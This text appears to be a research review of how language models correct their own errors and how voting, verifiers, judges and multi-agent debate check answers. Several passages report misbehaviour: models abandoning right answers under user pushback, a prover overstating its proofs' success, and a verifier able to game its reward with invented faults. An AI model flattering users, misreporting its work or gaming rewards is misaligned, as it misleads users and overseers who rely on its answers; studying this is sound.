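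Li concludes that stronger models make deeper errors, which are harder to correct. The evidence is that DeepSeek-Chat repaired five of 30 errors. The 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from 6% to 35% and includes the repair rates of both other models, which are old and weak by current standards. Li also says that hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek-Chat repaired eight errors with a hint and five without.

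Locating an error may be the hardest of the three. Tyen and colleagues (2024), cited in *The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026), found that models could repair an error if told where it was but could not find it themselves. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) tries to make errors easier to find by having a model write its reasoning in separate steps. One version of the method also returns to the first answer if the model ends its revision with low confidence. That version brought consistent gains in models with 14 to 120 billion parameters, but models with 3 to 8 billion often did best with no revision.

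### The arithmetic of a revision round

Revision can spoil right answers as well as fix wrong ones. Let $a$ be the accuracy before a round of revision, $h$ the share of right answers it spoils and $f$ the share of wrong answers it fixes. The new accuracy is

$$a' = a(1-h) + (1-a)f.$$

Revision can lower a model's accuracy even when it is three times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right, and revision spoils 5% of the right answers and fixes 15% of the wrong ones. The model loses 40 right answers and gains 30, so its accuracy falls from 80% to 79%.

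Rearranging the formula shows that revision helps only if

$$a < \frac{f}{f+h}.$$

With the rates in the example, the limit is 75%. A model that starts at 60% would rise to 63% after one round, and further rounds at the same rates would bring any model closer to 75%, from above or below. Miranda's formula for a system that goes off track and returns has the same balance point. For revision to raise accuracy, $f$ has to be more than four times $h$ at 80% accuracy and more than 19 times $h$ at 95%. A strong model therefore has to be very selective about which answers it changes. If it changes only the answers it flags as doubtful, $h$ can't exceed the share of right answers that it flags by mistake.

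*Beyond Output Critique* (Wan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the effect of revision depends on a model's starting accuracy. The paper reports tests of several revision methods on the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24. With Self-Refine, a 2023 method in which a model criticises its answer and rewrites it, GPT-4o and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 each fixed a third of their wrong answers. GPT-4o made 65% of its right answers wrong, compared with 45% for DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4o's accuracy still rose from 17% to 34%, because it had few right answers to lose, while DeepSeek-R1's fell from 85% to 52%.

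### From prompted revision to backtracking

Early methods such as Self-Refine relied on prompts alone. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2023) reported that revision without feedback often failed to improve reasoning and sometimes lowered accuracy. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz et al., 2026) notes that some of the gains reported earlier had depended on correct labels. A program with the answer key can stop revising as soon as the answer is right, which a user without the key can't do. No right answer then becomes wrong, so $h$ is zero and every repair counts as a gain.

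Researchers then tried to train models to correct their own mistakes. SCoRe, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to improve on its first attempt. DeepSeek-R1 (2025) learnt to backtrack, dropping one line of reasoning and trying another, without any special reward for corrections. Many readers took the model's use of "wait" as a sign that it had learnt to catch its own errors.

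### What backtracking achieves

*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed count. The team collected 3,427 responses to mathematics problems from each of eight open reasoning models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters. Another language model marked every line of the reasoning that stated a possible answer, and human reviewers accepted 94% of a sample of these marks. They then compared each answer with the next one in the same chain of thought and called the text between them a reflection.

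Over 90% of the reflections left the answer unchanged, whether it was right or wrong. For most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The models generated between 17% and 48% of their tokens after the first answer, which raised their accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. They also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

The 2% figure understates how useful reflection is, because it includes reflections that followed a right answer and had nothing to fix. In another experiment, Kang and colleagues had a small model stop Qwen3-8B as soon as it stated an answer. This saved 30% of the tokens but lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%. Continuing past the first answer had therefore removed up to a fifth of the errors, though part of the drop may come from the small model stopping Qwen3-8B too early. The 2% figure also leaves out mistakes that a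 model corrects before it states its first answer, so it is weak evidence about backtracking in the middle of a calculation.

Reinforcement learning seems to improve a model's first answer far more than its later checking of that answer. Kang and colleagues compared two models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, before and after reinforcement learning. First-answer accuracy rose by 7.7 points in the smaller model and 4.6 in the larger, while the gain from later reflection grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points.

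*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) examines what two reasoning models write after they have answered. It found that DeepSeek-R1 corrected only five wrong answers by checking them, and all five corrections were to the format. QwQ corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones. Most of the checking repeated the earlier reasoning.

Small models do equally poorly when they change approach partway through their reasoning. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) trained Qwen2.5 and Llama models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and sliding-block puzzles. They recorded over a million chains of thought during training and used GPT-4o to find places where a model abandoned its strategy. This happened in about 6% of responses, which were usually less accurate than the rest, and it did not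 become more common as training continued. The lower accuracy doesn't prove that changing strategy did harm, because a model may be more likely to change when it is already doing badly on a problem.

Frequent revision also accompanies failure in long chains of thought by Qwen3-8B. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) examined 6,000 attempts at 60 AIME competition problems. Wrong attempts contained more backtracking than right ones at the same relative point in the text, and more bursts of it near the end. Eleven other pairings of a model and a dataset showed the same pattern. A cluster of late corrections could therefore be a sign that an attempt is failing, though an isolated correction is a poor one.

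Asking a model to reconsider works better when the model is uncertain. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro measured the entropy of the token probabilities in each response, which is high when the model is unsure what to write next. Asking the model to reconsider and solve the problem again when entropy was high raised accuracy by 8.41 points on the mathematics problems and by less on the puzzles. The formula above suggests that this works because uncertain responses are less often right, so revision can spoil fewer correct answers.

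Backtracking does help in one unusual kind of model, which reasons through repeated internal computation and writes no chain of thought. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) counted a reversal whenever such a model favoured one answer for at least three steps and then settled on another. The model reversed its answer on about 32% of questions, and its accuracy on these was 34% higher than on the others. It ended on the right answer after 52% of reversals. In 72% of reversals, it had abandoned the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, which suggests it was moving away from a superficial match.

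### Corrections that never reach the page

Models can also correct an error without showing the correction in their written chain of thought. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) placed errors in the reasoning of four open models and let them continue. On grade-school problems, three DeepSeek-R1 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters gave the right final answer without correcting the error in the text in 55% to 78% of cases, and corrected it openly in fewer than 6%. The fourth model, Qwen3-4B, openly recovered from 43% of the errors on these problems and 82% on harder ones.

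Counts of visible corrections therefore underestimate how often a model recovers from its mistakes. The finding is less reassuring for anyone who needs the reasoning itself to be correct. A wrong line does little harm in a word problem if the final answer is right, but it makes a proof invalid.

### The self-correction blind spot

A model may fail to correct an error because it doesn't know better, or because it does but continues anyway. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these cases by placing the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continues. For example, the user asks for 1 + 1 and the text already contains the answer 3. If a model corrects the error in the user's message but not in its own reply, lack of knowledge can't explain the failure.

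The blind spot is the relative drop in successful corrections:

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{right final answer} \mid \text{error in own reply})}{P(\text{right final answer} \mid \text{error in user's message})}.$$

Tsui measured how much less often language models recover from an error in their own reply than from the same error in a user's message. This percentage drop is called the blind spot, so a model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors and 20% of the same errors in its own reply has a blind spot of 75%. Tsui tested 14 open models without reasoning training on trivial questions with obviously wrong answers, grade-school problems with a planted mistake, and mathematics solutions in which language models had made real mistakes. The average blind spot was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the few commercial models that let a user write the start of a reply, had a blind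 spot of 41.4%.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The table shows the share of correct final answers when the error was in the model's own reply, averaged over the three sets.

| Model without reasoning | No addition | With "Wait" | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 57% | 90% | 91% |
| Phi-4 | 33% | 70% | 71% |
| Qwen3-32B | 5% | 79% | 89% |

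Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and Tsui traces the difference to training data. Most of the ordinary training conversations he examined had no words such as "wait" or "hold on" in the replies. Typical examples written by reasoning models had between 30 and 170. When he trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 such examples, nearly all from outside mathematics, its blind spot on the three mathematical sets shrank by 76%.

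Kang and colleagues seem to contradict this. They trained two chat models on sets of long worked solutions in which the share containing a successful correction ranged from 0% to 100%. The share had no effect on how often the models followed a wrong answer with a right one, which stayed between 3.6% and 5.9%. But all the training solutions contained plenty of rechecking, even when the first answer was right. Training may teach a model to recheck its answers without teaching it to find errors that it lacks the knowledge to recognize.

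Tsui's results on natural errors support this reading. When he took mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The test doesn't show whether they missed the rest because they lacked knowledge or for some other reason. Tsui warns that the 64.5% figure depends on planted errors and doesn't estimate how often models overlook their own mistakes in actual use. The test of "Wait" also used only replies that contained an error, so it doesn't show how many right answers the word would turn into wrong ones.

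### The same claim under another label

Chen and colleagues tested which feature of the text makes the difference. Software for AI agents labels each piece of text with a role, such as a user's message, a tool's output or the agent's own thoughts. They planted a wrong claim in an agent's thoughts, for instance that 5 × 16 is 96, and kept only tasks in which the agent didn't correct it unprompted. In one version, they then told the agent to audit its reasoning. In the others, they did the same but first repeated the claim verbatim as a user's message, a calculator's output or a note in the system's memory.

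The experiment covered 12 combinations of a model and a type of task, with 30 tasks in each. A correction counted only if the agent explicitly rejected the claim. In ten of the 12 combinations, at least one of the external labels raised the correction rate significantly, with gains of 23 to 93 percentage points for the best label. Qwen2.5-72B corrected 17% of the arithmetic errors when told to audit its thoughts and 70% when the claim also appeared as a memory note. On logic puzzles, Llama-3.3-70B's correction rate rose from 0% to 93% when the claim came from the user.

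Chen and colleagues tested whether repeating the claim had simply pointed the agent to the error. Repeating it inside the agent's own thoughts raised the correction rate by only 7 points. General warnings didn't help much either, and one telling Qwen2.5-72B that its earlier thoughts might contain errors lowered the rate to 3%.

Relabelling helped agents flag errors more than it helped them solve problems. Many of the agents had already recalculated the right value without mentioning the wrong one, and relabelling did not significantly change their final answers. With 30 tasks per combination, however, shifts of up to 17 points were not statistically significant, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Flagging still matters if another program or a person will reuse the intermediate results. The method requires someone to know which claim is wrong, and it adds little in models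 that already flag errors. In a small check, DeepSeek-R1 rejected the wrong claim in every trial, whatever its label.

The label also affects which errors an agent accepts. In a separate test, Qwen2.5-72B adopted a wrong claim in 83% of arithmetic tasks when the claim appeared in its own thoughts, but in at most 3% when the same claim came from outside. This fits the earlier finding that models continue from a wrong number in their own output. But when the outside claim came from a memory note, a single instruction to treat the note as true raised adoption from 3% to 70%.

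### Tasks on which a second look helps

The blind spot experiments use planted errors, but in June 2026 Stav and colleagues published a test of ordinary revision, in which a model answers a question, sees its answer again and may change it. They tested five current or recent models on several kinds of task, including BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning problems; Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions; and SAT, the problem of setting variables to true or false so that a logical formula comes out true. A SAT solution can be very hard to find but is straightforward to check.

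The paper reports fixed and spoiled answers as shares of all questions. The last two columns of the table convert those shares into $f$ and $h$.

| Task | Model | Before | After | Wrong answers fixed ($f$) | Right answers spoiled ($h$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | Mistral Large | 35% | 65% | 50% | 6% |
| SAT | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76% | 94% | 74% | 0% |
| SAT | DeepSeek V3.1 | 79% | 93% | 68% | 1% |
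| BBEH, multiple choice | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35% | 35% | 20% | 38% |
| BBEH, multiple choice | Gemini 3 Pro | 84% | 85% | 25% | 3% |
| HLE, multiple choice | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11% | 14% | 12% | 77% |
| HLE, multiple choice | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34% | 35% | 16% | 27% |

On SAT, the models fixed at least half of their errors and changed few or no right answers to wrong ones. At the other extreme, on HLE, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 77% of its right answers to wrong ones, but its score still rose slightly because nearly 90% of its first answers were wrong. Its second answer was right 12% of the time after a wrong first answer and 23% of the time after a right one, so revising was close to making a fresh guess. Neither of the HLE gains in the table was statistically significant.

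Revision tended to help more on BBEH subtasks that two language models rated as easier to verify (a correlation of 0.65) and on those they rated as needing more reasoning (0.54). Stav and colleagues did not test whether using the same amount of computing to generate extra independent answers would have helped more.

Ease of checking can't be the whole explanation, since anyone can check a solution to the Game of 24 in seconds, yet Self-Refine lowered DeepSeek-R1's score on it from 85% to 52%. The form of the revision prompt also matters. Wan and colleagues got better results by having the model first describe the problem abstractly, including its variables and constraints, and then solve it again. This prompt raised DeepSeek-R1's score from 85% to 86% and GPT-4o-mini's from 39% to 88%. Some of the losses with other prompts may also reflect formatting, since bad arithmetic can't easily explain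 why one method took o3-mini from 87% to exactly 0%.

The newer results don't support Li's claim about stronger models either. Gemini Pro, the most accurate of the five models that Stav and colleagues tested, fixed the smallest share of its errors on the open-ended BBEH questions but the second-largest share on the multiple-choice ones.

### Answers under challenge

Users often ask a model to recheck an answer by expressing doubt. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026), who work at the technology company TELUS Digital, asked four models 200 mathematics and reasoning questions. They replied to each answer, right or wrong, with "Are you sure?" or, in a separate run, "You are wrong!" The table's percentages are calculated from the number of changed answers they report.

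| Model | Right at first | Fixed, "Are you sure?" | Spoiled | Right after | Fixed, "You are wrong!" | Spoiled | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 23% | 1% | 174 | 35% | 8% | 166 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 9% | 54% | 67 | 16% | 23% | 114 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 14% | 7% | 132 | 16% | 71% | 49 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 9% | 8% | 79 | 14% | 19% | 77 |

GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 began with almost the same accuracy but reacted to challenges in opposite ways. GPT-5.2 gave up more than half of its right answers after a mild question, but fewer than a quarter after a flat contradiction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly kept its right answers after the question but gave up 71% of them when contradicted. All four models tested now have successors, so the figures illustrate a kind of failure rather than how the latest models perform.

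These changes are at least partly a response to the user. Saadat and Nemzer attribute them to training on human ratings, which can favour an agreeable reply over a correct one. "You are wrong!" is also a claim about the answer, and usually a false one for the three more accurate models, so giving way to it isn't purely a failure of self-correction. "Are you sure?" is the fairer test because it contains no information about the answer.

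Saadat and Nemzer also asked each model for its confidence from 1 to 100, adding the number to its score if the answer was right and subtracting it if the answer was wrong. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest average, 69.0, and they describe its confidence as well aligned. But a model that got 169 of 200 answers right would also average 69 by stating 100 every time, so a high average doesn't show that confidence tracked correctness. Gemini's responses to "Are you sure?" are better evidence that something distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. The question changed whether its answer was right in nine cases, and seven of those changes were from wrong to right, compared with six of 78 for GPT-5.2.

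## Checking answers by voting and with other models

A model that reviews its own answer often misses its mistakes, and sometimes changes a correct answer to a wrong one. Developers can instead sample the same model many times and compare the results, or have other models check its work. Both methods raise accuracy on many tasks, but they fail when the extra samples or the other models repeat the original mistake.

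### Majority voting

In majority voting, a program samples many solutions to one problem and returns the most common final answer. The aim here is a better answer, though agreement between samples can also be used to measure confidence. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 40% of samples and no single wrong answer in more than 20%. Over hundreds of samples, the right answer is almost certain to be the most common. But if the model gives the right answer in 30% of samples and one particular wrong answer in 45%, voting will almost certainly return that wrong answer.

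With enough samples, the accuracy of voting equals the share of problems for which the model's most likely answer is right. Voting removes random errors but not systematic ones, as Hägele and colleagues found when they averaged repeated answers.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) shows how low that limit can be. It uses 10,000 published solutions by Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, to each of 128 competition mathematics problems. Overall, 27% of the solutions were right, and majority voting levelled off at about 43%. Yet the model produced the right answer at least once on 98% of the problems. On more than half of the problems, the model sometimes wrote the right answer but wrote a particular wrong answer more often.

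Voting also needs answers that a program can match, such as numbers or multiple-choice options. Two correct proofs of a theorem rarely look alike, so a program can't count them as votes for the same answer.

### Best-of-n selection and the precision formula

In best-of-n selection, a model writes $n$ candidate answers and a verifier picks one. A right answer can therefore be chosen even when it is in the minority, if the verifier identifies it. The verifier may be an ordinary language model instructed to judge answers, or a reward model trained to score them.

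How far anyone can trust the chosen answer depends on the verifier's precision, the share of accepted answers that are in fact right. Let $p$ be the share of candidates that are right, $t$ the share of right candidates that the verifier accepts, and $f$ the share of wrong candidates that it accepts. Accepted right answers then make up $pt$ of all candidates and accepted wrong answers $(1-p)f$, so

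$$\text{precision} = \frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f}.$$

A verifier that judges 90% of candidate answers correctly can still accept mostly wrong ones if most of the candidates are wrong. For example, if 50 of 1,000 candidates are right, a verifier that accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones will accept 45 right answers and 95 wrong ones. Its precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, is 45/140, or 32%.

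The value of a second check depends on which answers it gets wrong.

| Checks | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| One | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| Two with independent errors | 40.5 | 9.5 | 81% |
| Two, where the second accepts half of the wrong answers left | 40.5 | 47.5 | 46% |
| Two with errors on the same answers | 45 | 95 | 32% |

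Each independent check multiplies the odds that an accepted answer is right by $t/f$, which is 9 here. The odds rise from 1:19 to 9:19 after one check and 81:19 after two. A third independent check would raise precision to 97%, but the three checks together would reject 27% of the right answers. A check that makes the same errors as the previous one does not improve the odds, even if repeated.

Language models used as judges can accept far more than 10% of wrong answers. Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight such judges on Llama-3.1-70B's solutions to MATH-500, a set of competition problems. On average, the judges accepted 93% of the right answers and 51% of the wrong ones. By the formula, a judge with those rates has a precision of 88% if four fifths of the candidates are right, but only 9% if one in twenty is. A judge that seems dependable on problems the model usually solves can therefore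 be nearly useless on problems the model usually fails.

### Why more samples reach a ceiling

One might hope to make up for a weak model by sampling until the verifier accepts something. If each candidate has the same chance of being right, and the system returns one accepted candidate at random, Iyengar's formula for the chance of returning a right answer after $N$ samples is

$$S_N = \text{precision} \times \bigl(1-(1-s)^N\bigr),$$

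where $s = pt + (1-p)f$ is the chance that the verifier accepts a given candidate. The second factor is the chance that it accepts at least one. More samples push that factor towards 1 but leave precision where it was. The table continues the example with a single check, for which $s$ is 14%.

| Samples | Some candidate is right | Returned answer is right | Returned answer is wrong | Nothing accepted |
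|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4.5% | 9.5% | 86% |
| 10 | 40% | 25% | 53% | 22% |
| 50 | 92% | 32% | 68% | under 0.1% |

With 50 samples, the system almost always has a right answer among its candidates, but it returns a wrong answer two thirds of the time. The extra computing has mostly turned visible failures, where the system returned nothing, into wrong answers that passed a check.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that resampling has a ceiling on short programming tasks. They accepted programs that passed a benchmark's original tests, then ran them against a much larger hidden set. Accepted programs from weaker models failed the hidden tests more often than those from stronger models. Many of the weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

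They also asked how many attempts are worth making if a wrong program does harm. The best number was often five or fewer, even when they ignored the compute that attempts use. A problem that takes many attempts is usually hard, and an accepted program for a hard problem is more likely to be wrong. When a wrong program did more harm than a right one did good, the best number for some weak models was zero.

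Iyengar's tests, published in October 2026, again found a ceiling, though mostly with models from 2024. But the argument applies to any verifier that accepts some wrong answers, regardless of the model's age.

Iyengar also measured how often wrong programs pass the original tests. The rate rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, to 31% for GPT-4o. He presents this as a replication of the 2024 work, but the main comparison there was the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which falls as models improve. Both trends can occur together because stronger models write fewer wrong programs, even though the tests miss a larger share of them. For example, if a weak model is right 10% of the time, a strong one is right 90% of the time, and the tests pass every correct program, then at the two rates above, 88% of the weak model's accepted programs are correct, compared with 97% of the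 strong model's.

Choosing the candidate with the highest score, rather than any that passes, can raise or lower the maximum accuracy, which then depends on how many of the top-scoring answers are right. Iyengar tried this with a score that combines many judges and reward models. On MATH-500, this method selected right answers 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% using the judges' verdicts. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it selected right answers about 43% of the time, compared with 46–49% using a single judge.

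### Grading step by step

A process reward model scores every step of a solution instead of only the final answer. It can reject an argument with a faulty step in the middle and show the writer where to fix it.

False alarms add up over many steps, however. If a grader wrongly flags 2% of correct steps and one flag is enough to reject a solution, a flawless 30-step solution passes only 55% of the time. A grader that checks each step in isolation may also miss that a step misuses an earlier result.

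In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) deal with this by rewriting the proof before checking it. A language model divides the proof into blocks, each with its assumptions, its conclusion and the argument that connects them. The model then checks each block separately, using the exact statements of the earlier results that the block relies on. A final pass separates serious objections from those about typos or harmless ambiguities.

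In one olympiad proof, an early lemma established that a set can't contain both a number and its negative. A later lemma used this result as if it meant that all the set's nonzero members had the same sign, which is a much stronger claim. The mismatch was plain with the two statements side by side, and the checker rejected the later lemma.

The Stanford team tested the method with GPT-5.4 mini on 200 proofs that leading models had written for competition problems. Over eight runs, block checking and a plain judge each found about 90% of the faulty steps, but block checking raised fewer false alarms. If one objection in any run is enough to reject a step, more runs catch more real errors but also reject more good steps.

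### Errors that models share

The table of double checks suggests using a different model for the second check, which assumes that it will make different mistakes. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) gave early reason to doubt this. All 37 models in the study got the same 160 questions wrong on a test of more than 12,000, and on one of those questions they all chose the same wrong option out of nine.

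Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this on a larger scale in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. In one collection, 71 models answered 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the wrong options. Two models' errors coincided more often if the same company had built them. They also coincided more often when both models were more accurate, even if different companies had built them.

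Shared errors distort the verdicts of a model used as a judge. Kim and colleagues graded each model by comparing its answers with a judge model's answers. The judge marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same error, so it overrated models weaker than itself, particularly those from its own company. It underrated stronger models because it marked their right answers wrong when its own answers were wrong.

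A vote among different models has the same problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of its questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. Weak models alone don't explain the gap, because 15 models that were each right only 70% of the time would reach 95% by majority vote if they erred independently. But the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

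At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. When 15 models choose from a few options, one will often be right by luck, so this result is not enough to support the paper's conclusion that the models collectively know the answers.

More judges help only when wrong answers do not fool most of them. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers in Iyengar's data convinced at least six of the eight judges. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of one raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 51% to 53%, and the accuracy of the selected answers hardly changed. On GPQA, the same step reduced the share of wrong answers accepted by a quarter and raised final accuracy by 1.2 to 4.8 points, depending on the number of candidate answers. This difference was not obvious beforehand from the two sets of questions. Iyengar recommends measuring a verifier on a small sample of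 answers already marked right or wrong. Probes also need such answers, and unsolved problems do not have them.

### Debate among agents

In a debate, several agents answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own, and then a final agent or a vote decides the result. The hope is that an agent with a good argument will persuade the others, but this is hard to guarantee. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) develops a mathematical theory for agents whose checks may leave a claim unsettled but don't approve a false one. The theory excludes ordinary debate, in which a message can be persuasive, confident and wrong.

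*Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) examined six systems that imitate a meeting of medical specialists. The systems answered questions about medical knowledge, research papers and medical images, 14,400 cases in total, using models such as GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2. In each run, one model played every part, from the radiologist to the chair.

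Discussion among agents raised accuracy for some combinations of model and question set but lowered it for many others, especially when the model already did well alone. A language model used to audit the discussions for failures found that in 98% of cases, agents repeated their initial views instead of returning to the evidence. In one case, an agent picked the right answer about a pathology image but described a surgical clamp that wasn't there. The other agents built on that description, and the group unanimously chose a wrong answer.

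The systems overruled a correct minority in 5% of all cases. That share is low partly because this can happen only when the agents disagree and the majority is wrong. At the stages where the system combined the agents' views, the share rose from about 4% in the first round to 17–19% in later rounds. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (2026), which describes the research as covering 3,600 cases, gives a much higher figure of 24–38%, so the rate is still very uncertain. It also lists confident agreement on a wrong answer as one of the main failures and attributes this to the agents' shared weaknesses.

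The auditing program also makes mistakes. Medical experts checked 200 failures it had flagged and rejected 48, a precision of 76%. These errors leave little doubt about the 98% figure but more about the rarer failures.

Discussion did sometimes help. In one case, a reviewer went back to the study's data and pointed out that 30 attempts might be too few to dismiss two misplaced breathing tubes, and the discussion changed direction. Most agents, however, only restated what someone had already said.

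### A million steps without an error

Voting works best when the right answer is already by far the most likely one and mistakes occur in different places each time. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system built around those conditions. Its task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading reasoning models almost always failed with more than about six disks.

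MAKER calls a model separately for each move. The prompt contains the strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the resulting position. The prompt leaves out the rest of the history, so a long record of text can't interfere with the model's answer.

The system samples replies for a move until one answer is $k$ votes ahead of every other. If a single reply is right with probability $q$, and all the wrong replies give the same answer, which is the worst case, the chance that the right answer wins is

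$$\frac{q^k}{q^k + (1-q)^k}.$$

Meyerson and colleagues, most of them at the company Cognizant, used gpt-4.1-mini, an inexpensive model without trained reasoning. Its normal replies were wrong about once in 1,000 moves. At that rate, the formula gives these chances of a perfect run:

| Lead required ($k$) | Chance of 1,048,575 right moves |
|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | practically zero |
| 2 | 35% |
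| 3 | 99.9% |

With $k$ set to 3, MAKER completed the puzzle without an error. The required lead $k$ grows with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a much longer task would need only a few more votes per move.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, so the team tried to reduce correlations between them. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, and replies in the wrong format tended to contain confused reasoning. MAKER discarded both kinds and sampled again. When the researchers instead repaired the format and kept long replies, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than expected if errors were independent. Even with the discards, one move needed 18 rounds of voting.

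MAKER had a complete plan, and the team knew the correct move at every step, so they could measure the error rate in advance and choose $k$ accordingly. Each reply also had a fixed format, which let a program compare it with others. The researchers acknowledge that a short conventional program solves the puzzle perfectly, and they meant only to test whether models can carry out a known procedure. They leave open how a system could automatically find the right steps for a new problem. Voting would also fail on any step where a wrong answer is more likely than the right one.

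### A prover trained with its own verifier

Proofs are too long and varied for voting, so DeepSeek trained a model to judge them. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) started with 17,503 contest problems that ask for a proof. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote solutions, and mathematicians graded a sample of them, giving 1 to a complete proof, 0.5 to one with minor gaps and 0 to a fundamentally flawed one. The team then used reinforcement learning to train a verifier to describe the faults in a proof and predict its grade. The reward was higher the closer the predicted grade was to the mathematicians' grade.

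The verifier could earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right grade while describing faults that did not exist. The team therefore had experts grade the verifier's critiques too, and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the faults were real. When the team added the meta-verifier's rating to the reward, its average score for the critiques' quality rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's grades remained as accurate as before.

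The model that writes the proofs had a weakness like those in the previous section. When asked to assess its own proof as it wrote it, it tended to claim success even if the verifier easily found flaws. The researchers changed its reward so that it also had to grade itself. If $s$ is the verifier's grade, $s'$ the model's grade for its own proof and $m$ the meta-verifier's rating of its self-assessment, a correctly formatted response earns

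$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,m.$$

The model gets a reward of 0 for a worthless proof that it rates as perfect, 0.24 for the same proof with an accurate account of its flaws, and 1 for a complete proof that it correctly rates as complete. Like the calibration rewards described earlier, this scheme gives a model credit for reporting an error, but the grade comes from a trained verifier instead of an answer key.

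The prover's mistakes become harder to spot as it improves, so the verifier needs harder examples. The team got them by running the verifier many times on each new proof and using the meta-verifier to confirm the faults the verifier reported. This process entirely replaced the human graders in the last two rounds of training.

For the hardest problems, the final model wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then revised the best of them for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. Mathematicians graded the results. The model fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, a contest for American and Canadian undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90.

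Every problem the model fully solved had a proof that passed all 64 checks. But the same model made all the checks, so they were not independent, and 24 contest problems are too few to show how often a flawed proof would pass. The method also depended on experts who could grade the first proofs with confidence, and contest problems have short solutions and clear marking standards.

### Whether checking is easier than solving

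The case for all these methods rests partly on the idea that checking an answer is easier than finding it. This is clearly true when a short procedure can check the answer, as with the SAT problems in the previous section or a proof written in a formal language. It is not true of obscure facts, because a judge that never learnt them has to look them up.

Proofs in ordinary language fall between these cases. A checker can reject a proof by finding one real fault, which anyone can then examine, but to accept it the checker has to be satisfied that every step is sound and nothing is missing. Shao and colleagues relied on this difference when they had the meta-verifier confirm reported faults, which they found easier than finding faults from scratch.

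Models that solve problems well don't necessarily grade solutions equally well. Barkallah and colleagues cite a finding that Gemini Deep Think, which reached gold-medal level at the 2025 IMO, graded IMO proofs with only 50% accuracy. Since grades range from 0 to 7, that is probably better than chance, but it is far too low to accept proofs based on the model's grades alone.

In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (October 2026), Ospanov, Feng and colleagues compared 20 models with human experts. They inserted subtle errors into correct solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad to make 48 flawed or incomplete versions. Two human graders gave the same score out of 7 on 58% of the versions and came within one point on 85%. On a measure that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, the two graders agreed with each other better than any model agreed with the human grades.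 The set covers only six problems, and planted errors may differ from those models make naturally.

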